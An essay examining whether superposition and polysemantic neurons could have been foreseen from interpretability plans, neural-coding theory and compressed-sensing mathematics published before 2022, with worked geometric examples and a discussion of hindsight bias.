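# Was superposition in neural networks foreseeable? The evidence open to interpretability plans before 2022

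## Neurons, features and what it would mean to foresee superposition

In superposition, a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a car in an image. A layer's dimensions are the separate numbers it puts out for each input. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what networks compute, and how, from their internal numbers. That work would be easier if each neuron stood for one feature. Often a neuron responds to several unrelated features, and superposition is the leading explanation.

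Much of the field's later effort has gone into getting around this obstacle, which raises the question whether evidence published before 2022 should have warned the people who planned the work. They already knew of the problem in March 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues published the main text of the circuits programme, a plan to understand networks through their features and the weights that connect them. In it they named both many-featured neurons and superposition. It remains unclear how far they, or anyone else, could have foreseen the extent of the problem and how much it would hinder the work.

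### Three features in two neurons

A neuron is one unit of a network layer. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The output is its activation. A layer of two neurons therefore gives two numbers for each input, which define an arrow on a plane with one neuron's activation on each axis. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of the neurons. The simplest case is a single neuron, which is the direction along its own axis.

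*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions. The more strongly a feature is present, the longer the arrow in its direction, and when several features are present their arrows add up. Suppose a two-neuron layer has to represent three features, a car, a dog and a clock, with directions 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equilateral triangle is the best layout in two dimensions for three equally important and equally rare features. If the neurons' nonlinear function allows negative outputs, as some do, a car produces the activations (1, 0), a dog (−0.5, 0.87) and a clock (−0.5, −0.87).

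To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces any negative result with zero. When only a car is present, the sums are 1 for "car" and −0.5 for each of the other features, so the layer correctly outputs exactly 1 for "car" and 0 for the others.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading: car | Reading: dog | Reading: clock |
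|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic, or "pure" in the texts of 2020. Neuron 1 rises for cars and falls for dogs and clocks. Neuron 2 stays flat for cars, rises for dogs and falls for clocks. A researcher who looked only at the images that activate neuron 2 most would find dogs, call it a dog detector and miss the clocks.

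The fourth row shows interference, the error that arises when one feature's activity is partly read as another's. The car and the dog are both fully present, but each is read at half strength because each contributes −0.5 to the other's sum. A dog at strength 0.4 beside a full-strength car would disappear, since 0.4 − 0.5 is below zero. All three features together cancel out, leaving the layer in the same state as when no feature is present.

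Whether this matters depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature appears in the inputs. If each of the three appears independently in half of all inputs, two or more coincide half the time and the scheme is useless. If each appears in one input in a hundred, two or more coincide in only about three inputs in ten thousand, so the layer can represent a third feature with almost no interference. Many real features are much rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues mention people with a modest public profile, including several of themselves, whom language models have learned about even though they presumably appear less than once in a million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes).

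Researchers disagree about the definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and write with one in mind, roughly that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and helps cause the concept's expression. This disagreement makes any statement that a network has more features than dimensions uncertain, since one has to know what to count.

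### Polysemanticity is not superposition

Polysemanticity is something a researcher observes about neurons. Superposition is an explanation of it, and other explanations are available.

With two features instead of three, the car can be placed at (0.71, 0.71) and the dog at (−0.71, 0.71). The two directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, so each neuron responds to both cars and dogs and is polysemantic by the definition above. The features still don't interfere. A car and a dog together give (0, 1.41), and the same reading procedure returns 1 for each. There are as many dimensions as features, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts one feature on each axis. No rotation does this for the triangle, where three directions share two axes. In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note on the older idea that a network spreads each item over many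 neurons, Olah (2023) calls the rotated arrangement distributed only in a trivial sense, because rotation doesn't change the geometry.

Polysemantic neurons have possible explanations other than superposition and rotation. In their survey, Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that such neurons can arise even when the network has enough neurons for all its features. Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may use concepts people have no word for, so a neuron whose responses look jumbled may have a single meaning that observers fail to recognise.

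Conversely, a representation can be in superposition without having any neurons to inspect. In a layer of neurons, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the features' directions before it acts changes the output. This makes the neurons' axes special, and such a set of axes is called a privileged basis. It gives features some reason to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. A word embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a word, has no privileged basis. One could rotate every embedding in the same way and rotate the next layer's weights to compensate, and the model would behave exactly as before. An embedding's individual coordinates therefore have no particular meaning, and Elhage and colleagues mostly reserve the word "neuron" for privileged axes. But an embedding can hold three features in two dimensions as easily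 as a layer of neurons can, with the same interference, because the readings depend only on the angles between the features' directions.

In a layer that has neurons, superposition always produces polysemantic ones, since three features cannot share two neurons without at least one neuron taking part in two or more features. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, so a published example is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. A result about word embeddings can be strong evidence even without any analysis of neurons.

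The difference matters to anyone who wants to list everything a network represents. If features line up with neurons, the list of neurons is the list of features. If the code is only rotated, a researcher can find one feature's direction, subtract it from the activations and search what is left, and the list is complete after as many rounds as there are dimensions. This method fails on the triangle. Once the car's direction is removed, the dog and the clock point in exactly opposite ways along a single line, so subtracting that line as the dog's also removes the clock. Elhage and colleagues want a complete list because it would support claims about what a model will never do, such as that no feature connected with deception plays a part in a given mechanism, and because it could reveal dangers nobody had thought to test for. A list with unknown gaps could not be relied on for either purpose.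 The hard part is finding the directions. Someone who already had them all could recover the separate features with compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has components.

### What would count as foreseeing it

"Superposition was foreseeable" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for each is different.

- Existence: some neurons are polysemantic. One well-documented neuron settles this.
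- Cause: superposition explains it. Polysemantic neurons alone cannot settle this, because a rotated code has them too.
- Extent: in language models most neurons are polysemantic. This takes a count over many neurons, in models of that kind.
- Cost: undoing superposition is slow and hard. Only attempts to undo it bear on this, or a good argument about how such attempts would go.

Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact. So at most, someone in 2019 could have foreseen that it would become the leading explanation.

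The word "foreseeable" also has several possible meanings. It could mean that someone had stated the claim in print, that a competent reader could have inferred it from published results, or that those results left the matter open but an experiment that was easy to run with the tools of the day would have tested it. The first standard is the easiest to check, but it is also easy to overrate. A sentence among a paper's open problems proves that its author had thought of the claim, but is little evidence of how much trouble the author expected. The experimental standard also requires that someone had a reason at the time to choose this experiment, since many others were easy to run. Inference is the hardest to judge fairly, because the judge already knows which inference turned out to matter.

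### The trouble with knowing the outcome

Psychologists call this last difficulty hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on it. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one, so three of the four received a false report. The experiment used four events and six versions of the test, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome occurred rated it more probable than students who had read only the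 passage, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who had read of a British victory put its probability at 57.2%, compared with 33.8% among those who knew no outcome.

The reports also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers given no outcome rated its relevance 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

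In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their answers still shifted by an average of 9.2 points. In the third, students had to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Those who knew the outcome overestimated the probability the others had given it by 8.7 points. Someone who asks today what a group of researchers should have seen in 2020 is in nearly the same position.

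Direct replications of these results have been mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one success, a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. But the case for the bias does not depend on the original vignettes. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites findings from many experimental and real-world settings, including patent evaluation and safety engineering. Some upward revisions are also justified. As Fischhoff grants, an outcome can teach people something true about how the world works. What researchers have learned about networks since 2022 does help identify which older results were informative, but it is a mistake to assume that people at the time had that knowledge.

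*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. Each source below is therefore judged by its date and against the contrary evidence available at that date. A planner in 2020 who knew of polysemantic neurons also knew of neurons in image classifiers that responded cleanly to curves, and should have included both in a forecast.

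The rule applies to the choice of sources too. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed the few earlier papers that later events had made relevant to superposition, much as the students who believed in a British victory picked out the sentence about the officers. A reader in 2019 had the same papers, but mixed in with the rest of a large literature.

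## What the interpretability plans of 2019 to 2021 said about neurons

The circuits programme did not assume that each neuron stands for one feature. Four documents published between November 2019 and October 2021 record Olah's plan. Over those two years, he changed his mind about what would happen in larger models and became less sure that superposition caused polysemantic neurons.

### The 2019 account and its predicted curve

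The earliest of the four documents is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher writing as evhub (2019). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do.) Hubinger had talked at length with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, but he warned readers that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah commented under the post that it was a pretty accurate description of his views at the time.

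Olah wanted to turn a whole network into code that people can read, as a programmer might recover a program's source code from its machine instructions. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. He thought this was possible because networks seemed to learn meaningful features, and anyone willing to put in the effort could understand them all. Hubinger sums up that effort as "just actually inspect every single neuron".

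Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's, explained in the comments that a "faithful" readable version should be able to replace the original network without affecting its accuracy, and that the team was not interested in approximations. By that standard, a researcher who finds a neuron's main meaning can ignore its other responses only if they make no difference to the network's results.

The plan's main use also required a complete account of a network's features. Olah hoped to audit networks before anyone deployed them, and his team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The alteration could be anywhere, so an auditor with an incomplete list of features might miss it.

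The post also describes a prediction about larger models, which Olah liked to draw as a curve of how easy models are to interpret as they become more powerful. The curve starts high because people can directly read the coefficients of simple models such as linear regression. It then falls because, Olah thought, models of middling power lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite match anything real. He thought more powerful models have room for the proper concepts, so the curve rises again until about human level. His example was that InceptionV1, the image classifier his team studied most, is easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less powerful one. Beyond human level, he expected the curve to fall again as models move on to concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

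If the curve was right, the networks that researchers found confusing in 2019 lay in the dip, and the stronger ones that companies were going to build anyway would have clearer concepts. Someone who believed this would expect waiting to help, and had less reason to spend years untangling the neurons of mid-sized models.

A confused concept differs from a polysemantic neuron. A network may have one blurred feature for "furry thing outdoors" where it needs "dog", whereas a neuron that responds to both cars and dogs may carry two clear features. Too few neurons could cause either problem, and whether a larger network would fix it depends on how many features are useful to that network. If 10,000 features are useful for a task, a layer of 1,000 neurons must fit in ten features per neuron, while a layer of 20,000 has neurons to spare. But if 20 times as many features are useful to the larger network,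 the crowding is as bad as before. Hubinger's post covers only the case in which growth helps.

The evidence for the rising part of the curve was thin. It consisted of Olah's general experience and one named pair of image classifiers, which differed in design as well as in power, and it included no language models. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, did not find the evidence strong.

Olah said the objections he usually heard were that his approach would fail on models that are very large, handle language, plan, or learn from rewards. He thought these reasonable and accepted that the work might stop making progress. The post doesn't mention polysemantic neurons, either among these objections or elsewhere. Olah knew about such neurons, since an earlier article he had worked on, *Feature Visualization*, discussed one. Either he ranked the problem low in 2019 or it did not come up when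 he described his views to Hubinger.

### The plan of March 2020

Four months later, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) asked what people would learn about networks if they were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. It made three claims, which it called speculative: features are the fundamental unit of networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits; and similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. The format came from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839 and was badly wrong about one. Olah and colleagues thought their research could survive if the third claim was false, but they regarded the first two as essential.

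"Zoom In" defines a feature as a direction, which need not be a single neuron, so its definition leaves room for superposition. It says that talking about single neurons is often most helpful, but that other combinations can be more useful, especially where neurons are polysemantic. Its glossary gives a formula for the connection between two directions in neighbouring layers, n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where n₁ and n₂ are the coordinates of the two directions and W is the table of weights between the layers. The formula multiplies each weight by the first direction's coordinate at the neuron where the weight starts and by the second direction's coordinate at the neuron where it ends, then adds the products.

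In the rotated code from the previous section, the car is at (0.71, 0.71) and the dog is at (−0.71, 0.71). Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives a weight of 0.71 from each of the two neurons. Both are polysemantic, so neither weight alone shows which animal or object matters. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the car and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for the dog, so the next neuron responds only to cars. A plan based on directions can therefore handle polysemantic neurons if researchers know the directions. *Zoom In* gives no general method for finding them, and most of its examples are single neurons.

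Olah and colleagues gave an impression of how common polysemantic neurons are, but no count. Thousands of hours with individual neurons had led them to believe that "the typical case" is for neurons, or sometimes other directions, to be understandable. They feared this was an "overly rosy picture", so they added that networks "often contain" polysemantic neurons, which could mean 5% of a network's neurons or 95%. They also listed superposition among the "motifs" of circuits, patterns that recur here and there. Another motif was a neuron that combines the detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. They do not seem to have thought of superposition as the normal condition of a layer.

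Nearly all of this evidence came from InceptionV1. "Zoom In" said that its work had only scratched the surface of that one model, but stated a belief that its claims held generally. It called the evidence for this generality anecdotal, since it consisted of a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, that also appeared in other image networks. That evidence had no bearing on how many neurons in a language model would be polysemantic.

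Even for the plans' best examples of single-feature neurons, the evidence didn't rule out other features. "Zoom In" (2020) gave seven kinds of evidence that curve detectors respond to curves, including artificial test images and a version of the circuit with weights set by hand. It still conceded that something other than curves might excite these neurons, if only rarely or weakly. A feature in superposition could do that, because it may contribute only a little to any one neuron.

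"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" says that polysemantic neurons "seem to result from" superposition. Its evidence is a single circuit, in which a car feature has its own neuron in one layer and is spread over mostly dog-detecting neurons in the next. The paper argues that later layers can recover the feature as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. A footnote adds that a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly so. The main parts of the explanation were therefore in print by March 2020, including the condition that the features should not occur together.

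*Zoom In* called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda" and gave a short calculation to show why. When two neurons have one meaning each, the weight between them also has one meaning, such as how strongly a wheel counts towards a car. When each neuron has five meanings, that single weight covers 25 pairings of meanings, which a researcher cannot consider individually. The number of combinations grows with every further layer. The paper describes a dog-head circuit that spans four layers, and a chain of four neurons with five meanings each would have 5⁴ = 625 possible readings.

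They hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one whose neurons are all pure, or to train networks that have no polysemantic neurons to begin with. Unfolding would give the three features that share two neurons in the previous section a neuron each, with new weights worked out by the formula above. But the formula requires the features' directions, so unfolding a network requires finding all of them first. If they were right about the cause, a network trained to have no polysemantic neurons would have room for fewer features, because it could not share neurons among them.

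Neither remedy came with a method or an estimate of the work involved. "Zoom In" described the problem as essentially the same one studied in existing research on "disentangling" representations, but noted that this research mostly dealt with known features in models that generate data. That task is easier because a researcher looking for hair colour can check whether a direction tracks it, while someone trying to list every feature in a network has no existing list to check against.

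### The interview and the call for proposals of 2021

By 2021 Olah had left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic. He discussed the plan that August in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. His method, which he called "almost stupidly simple", was to find out what each neuron does, how the neurons connect, and how this produces the network's behaviour. He said that features were usually, but not always, single neurons. He compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to the program's code, which one can read only after learning what the variables hold.

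Olah's greatest fear was that the method would not scale. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. One of his reasons for hope was the 2019 curve. He said that weak models entangle things, while the features of stronger models often become crisper. Wiblin asked whether weak models do this because they have to cram several concepts into the same place. Olah thought that was probably part of it and called this problem polysemanticity. He added that weak models may also lack the computing capacity to form the right concepts at all. He cited a paper by Jacob Hilton as perhaps the most rigorous evidence for the curve. In that paper, features became more interpretable as models trained on more diverse data, but the result doesn't show what happens when a network gets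 more neurons.

Later in the same interview Olah was more cautious. Asked what else might go wrong, he raised polysemanticity as a worry that people had voiced less. Wiblin found it natural in small networks but seemed surprised that large ones might have it too. Olah said that it certainly happened in medium-sized networks. He then made an argument missing from the 2019 post, that a larger model has more neurons but also more things that would be useful to represent. He did not know which effect would be larger. The problem might vanish in very large models, it might require unfolding, or careful researchers might work around it. He was also less sure of the cause than he and his colleagues had been in 2020. He now called lack of space "one theory" and thought that nobody really knew.

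Although he was the main advocate of the 2019 method of inspecting every neuron, he also described a serious problem with it. A feature might be "hiding between the neurons", with a very small presence in each of them, and inspecting single neurons would not reveal it. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and a feature's direction is spread evenly over all of them. Its coordinate on each neuron is then 1/√1000, or about 0.03. When the feature is fully present, each neuron changes by about 3% of what it would take to represent the feature alone. A researcher who collected the images that excite each neuron most could go through all 1,000 neurons without noticing the feature.

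It did not make him pessimistic about language models, which he had only very recently begun to study. He and his colleagues had already worked out a couple of simple circuits, which had seemed quite easy, and he saw no fundamental reason why the approach should fail. He expected language models to have features in their ordinary layers of neurons, as vision models do. He mentioned one new component, the attention heads, which relate each word to the words around it.

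Two months later the foundation Open Philanthropy (2021) made interpretability one of four research directions in a call for proposals on AI alignment. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran the call and published the text Olah had written for it, *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021). Olah proposed an "aspirational goal", to understand one modern network completely, and offered several tests of success. For one of them, researchers need a theory of what every neuron does, "or feature in another basis", meaning another set of directions. They then take the theories for one layer as given and show that the weights produce what the theories predict for the next. If this works at every layer, the explanation covers the whole network. But if a theory leaves out a neuron's second meaning, the check on the next layer starts from a false premise.

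Olah wrote that InceptionV1 came by far the closest to this goal, at about 30% reverse-engineered "as measured by neuron count". Counting neurons this way assumes that neurons are the items to be understood and that an explained neuron has nothing left to explain. Superposition undermines both assumptions. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and 5,000 features, and researchers have correctly identified the strongest feature of 300 neurons, they have covered 30% of the neurons but at most 6% of the features. In practice they could not calculate the second figure, because nobody knows how many features there are. Olah did say how he had measured, and he may have counted a polysemantic neuron as understood only once he knew all its meanings. Even so, his figure could not include the features hidden between neurons that he had described in the interview.

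His three main research directions were discovering features and circuits, scaling the approach to larger models, and resolving polysemanticity. He called scaling "the main weakness" and polysemanticity "another major challenge", and proposals on scaling were of particular interest. As an example of what success with scaling might look like, he imagined finding that a few large families of neurons account for most of a language model. Neurons are still the units of explanation in this example.

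The section on polysemanticity explains the harm with an example about bias. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor will probably conclude that the model is biased. But suppose a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls. The connection has nine possible readings, and it may exist only because cars have wheels. Elsewhere in the call, Olah asked for methods whose difficulty does not grow exponentially with the complexity of the computation. The difficulty of tracing polysemantic neurons through successive layers does grow exponentially, as the 625 readings of the four-neuron chain illustrate. By Olah's standard, the circuits approach needed a solution to polysemanticity before it could scale.

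In the text that Bergal and Beckstead published in 2021, Olah ended that section with questions for applicants. He asked whether anyone could measure polysemanticity automatically, without human judgement or assumptions about which features exist. He asked again about unfolding networks, and about training less polysemantic ones, perhaps by making their activations or weights sparser. He also asked whether networks become less polysemantic as they grow, or as they train on more varied or harder data, although the 2019 curve had implied that more powerful models would at least be less confused.

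### Which of the four claims the plans made

| Claim | November 2019 | March 2020 | August and October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Not mentioned | Stated, with an example | Stated |
| Cause | Lack of capacity, offered as the reason for confused concepts | Superposition, as the apparent cause | Superposition, as one theory |
| Extent in language models | No figure; concepts expected to become clearer as models improve | No figure; understandable neurons called typical, mainly on the evidence of one vision model | No figure; effect of size an open question |
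| Cost | Not mentioned | Major challenge, with two hoped-for remedies | Major challenge, ranked below scaling |

The claims about existence and cause pass the strictest test of foresight because both were in print by March 2020. The claim about extent is the one the plans came closest to denying. Olah never wrote that most neurons in language models would have a single meaning, but his judgements about the rising curve, the "typical case" and progress measured in neurons make more sense if he expected it. In 2021 he withdrew the prediction without making the opposite one. He had little to base a forecast on, since he was still asking for a way to measure polysemanticity.

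The plans left open how much work polysemanticity would add, and they probably underestimated it by treating polysemanticity and scaling as separate problems. The two are separate only if polysemanticity fades as models grow. If it persists, a model with a thousand times as many neurons has a thousand times as many polysemantic neurons to untangle, and polysemanticity, the lesser worry, becomes a large part of the scaling problem. Olah had both halves of this argument by August 2021, but neither the interview nor the call for proposals combines them.

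None of the four documents assumes one feature per neuron or names another plan that did. Olah and colleagues come closest when they remark that many researchers considered the existence of meaningful neurons almost trivial, while many others were deeply sceptical. But the belief that some neurons are meaningful is much weaker than the belief that every neuron has exactly one meaning. All four documents present the views of Olah and his close colleagues, so another group may have planned its work on the stronger assumption.

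## What mathematics and theories of neural coding implied

The idea that one unit can help to represent many things is much older than the circuits programme. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart gave the standard account in their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, part of the best-known work of connectionism, the school that modelled thinking with networks of simple units. In a local representation, each unit stands for one thing, whereas in a distributed one, a pattern of activity across many units stands for each thing, and each unit belongs to many patterns. A reader who learned about neural networks from this chapter had no reason to be surprised by a neuron that responds to both cars and dogs.

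The word "superposition" was also in use by 1990, but with other meanings. Paul Smolensky's definition, as restated in *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), is that a network uses superposition if it represents several facts together by summing its representations of each. Smolensky used such sums to store structured information, such as who did what in a sentence. In his tensor products, a network multiplies every coordinate of the vector for a role, such as "subject", by every coordinate of the vector for whoever fills it, then adds up the resulting tables for all the roles. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in papers of about 1990 and 1991 that superposition is what makes a representation distributed. He used "superposition" to mean that the same units represent several items at once.

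Neither Smolensky's nor van Gelder's definition of superposition requires more features than units. If a car and a dog each have their own neuron, a picture of both gives (1, 1), the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is superposition in Smolensky's sense, although both neurons are monosemantic. If the code is rotated so that both neurons respond to both features, still without interference, it is superposition in van Gelder's sense.

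Klindt and colleagues ran a test of the first kind on a vision model. They added the model's representations of a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat, and the sum resembled its representation of a photograph of both. Ten further examples confirmed the effect against a baseline. A network with more neurons than features could behave in the same way. A planner who read about "superposition" in this older literature would therefore have learned that networks add representations together and share neurons among features, but not that they represent more features than they have neurons.

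### Independent parts, or more items than units

"Distributed" was similarly ambiguous. Olah explains the ambiguity, as do Elhage and colleagues, with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. In 1989 Thorpe compared ways for on/off neurons to represent sixteen objects, four shapes in each of four colours. A local code has sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A second code has eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and represents a red circle by switching on "red" and "circle". A third uses four neurons to represent each object's number, from 0 to 15, in binary.

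The second and third codes are both distributed, the second because it breaks objects into independent parts, which Olah calls composition, and the third because it represents more items than it has neurons, which is superposition. Unlike the local code, the third code can become ambiguous when it represents two objects at once. If a red circle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, switching on both patterns gives 0111, which stands for a third object.

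Olah argues that the two strategies compete for the same space. Four on/off neurons have sixteen possible states. Four features that can occur in any combination use up all sixteen, and so do sixteen items that never occur together. A network therefore cannot have the full benefit of both generalisation from independent parts and more features than neurons, although distributed representations are sometimes described as offering both.

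A mixture is possible when features rarely coincide, because the combinations that never occur can be used to represent something else. Thorpe described a fourth code of this kind, in which neurons A and B together might represent "green", and each also helps represent other colours.

The general belief that networks use distributed representations was poor evidence for superposition, because it was equally good evidence for composition. Composition helps interpretability, since a researcher can understand every object by learning a short list of parts. The directions for gender and plural that researchers had found in word embeddings by 2013 were examples of composition.

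One argument in the 1986 chapter came closer to the modern hypothesis. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a wide range of positions, the ranges overlap, and the combination of active units identifies where something is. They noted that this works only if few things are present at once, because the units cannot distinguish many things crowded together. The sparsity condition was therefore published 34 years before *Zoom In*. However, each of their units responded to neighbouring values of one quantity, whereas the neurons that worried Olah and colleagues responded to unrelated things, such as cars and dogs.

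### How many directions fit into a layer

A short calculation shows that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, as *Zoom In* mentioned in a footnote. The overlap of two unit vectors is their dot product, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are identical. If each vector represents a feature, the overlap is also how much one feature at full strength disturbs the reading of the other.

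Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. The probability that their overlap exceeds a limit ε in absolute value is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Since n directions form about n²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs above the limit is below one if n is less than e^(mε²/4). At least one set of n directions must then have no such pair. With 1,000 dimensions and a limit of 0.2, this gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000 directions. With 2,000 dimensions it gives e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Mathematicians had known of this growth since at least 1984, when William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published their lemma.

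The growth depends heavily on the tolerance. With 1,000 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, the same formula gives only 12 directions, fewer than the 1,000 at right angles. In 1974, Lloyd Welch published a lower bound on the largest overlap among n directions in m dimensions: √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). The bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, which is the interference between the car, the dog and the clock, and about 0.03 for 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions.

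Small overlaps can also add up, so the geometry alone shows only that there is room for many features. Keeping every pair of directions apart doesn't guarantee that the features can be recovered from a sum, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If ten active features each overlap with an eleventh by 0.2, they can add 2 to its reading, twice what the feature itself would contribute. Usually the overlaps differ in sign and mostly cancel. With random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the total is typically about √(10/1000), or 0.1.

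### Compressed sensing

By 2006, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others had published the basic theorems of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering individual values from such sums. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) restate the central theorem in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. With suitable weights, one can exactly recover any list of n numbers, at most k of them nonzero, from about k log(n/k) measurements, each a weighted sum of the whole list. In a neural network, n is the number of features, k is the number active at once, and the measurements are the outputs of the neurons.

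If ten of 10,000 features are active, k log(n/k) is 10 × log(1,000), or about 69, using natural logarithms. The theorem multiplies this by a constant that depends on the weights and on how strict recovery must be. Even if the constant were 5, about 350 neurons could hold 10,000 features.

Counting shows why so few are enough. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten features out of 10,000, and 112 yes-or-no answers can identify any one of those choices. The logarithm of the number of choices is roughly k log(n/k), so the formula reflects the information needed to specify which features are active.

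To recover the features, a solver picks the combination with the smallest total strength among those that would produce the observed measurements. In the triangle of car, dog and clock, the three directions cancel out, so adding the same amount to all three features leaves both neurons unchanged. A car and a dog at strength 1 give the same activations as a car and a dog at 1.5 with a clock at 0.5. If features cannot be negative, the first combination has the smallest total, so the solver correctly returns it. A single layer recovers the car and dog at only 0.5 each. When all three features are present at strength 1, the solver also fails and returns nothing.

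How fast the required width grows depends on whether k, the number of active features, stays fixed as n, the total number of features, increases. If k stays at ten, the width rises only with the logarithm of n. Elhage and colleagues instead assume in their toy model that each feature is active in a fixed share of inputs, so both k and the required width grow in proportion to n.

| Number of features | Width if 10 are always active | Width if 1 in 1,000 is active |
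|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69 | 69 |
| 100,000 | 92 | 691 |
| 1,000,000 | 115 | 6,908 |

All widths leave out the constant factor. In the last column, the number of features per neuron stays at about 145 however large the layer is, so capacity grows linearly with m, not exponentially. Elhage and colleagues call this good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition, but add that the bound still allows superposition to grow dramatically as features become rarer. The same formula allows about 22 features per neuron if each feature appears in one input in a hundred, and about 72,000 if each appears in one in a million.

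Anyone willing to guess how rare features are could have calculated these figures in 2019. They bear on Olah's 2021 question of whether polysemanticity fades as networks grow. At a fixed density, the maximum number of features per neuron is the same for small and large layers, so the mathematics gave no reason to expect that size alone would remove polysemanticity. It also gave no reason to expect that real networks come close to that maximum.

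### What neuroscientists had made of sparsity

Neuroscientists had used related ideas since the 1990s. Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) trained a model to describe small patches of photographs of natural scenes as sums of a few elements from a learned dictionary. The elements became short edges at various angles, much like the patterns that cells in the brain's first visual area respond to. This method, called sparse coding or dictionary learning, is the natural tool for finding overlapping features.

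But neuroscientists usually drew a lesson that was nearly the opposite of superposition. As Elhage and colleagues note, neuroscientists tend to treat the neurons themselves as the sparse code, with each cell standing for one element. Interpretability researchers who use the method assume that the neurons are measurements and that the sparse code is hidden among them. A reader of the 1996 paper in 2019 could have found in it both a technique for undoing superposition and a respectable example of neurons for which that technique is unnecessary.

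Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky came much closer in a 2012 review article that explained compressed sensing to neuroscientists. Among other applications, they discussed how one brain region might send a sparse pattern of activity to another through a much smaller number of nerve fibres, with the receiving region reconstructing the original. This is very nearly the superposition hypothesis, applied to brains eight years before *Zoom In*, although they proposed only that brains could do this and did not show that they do.

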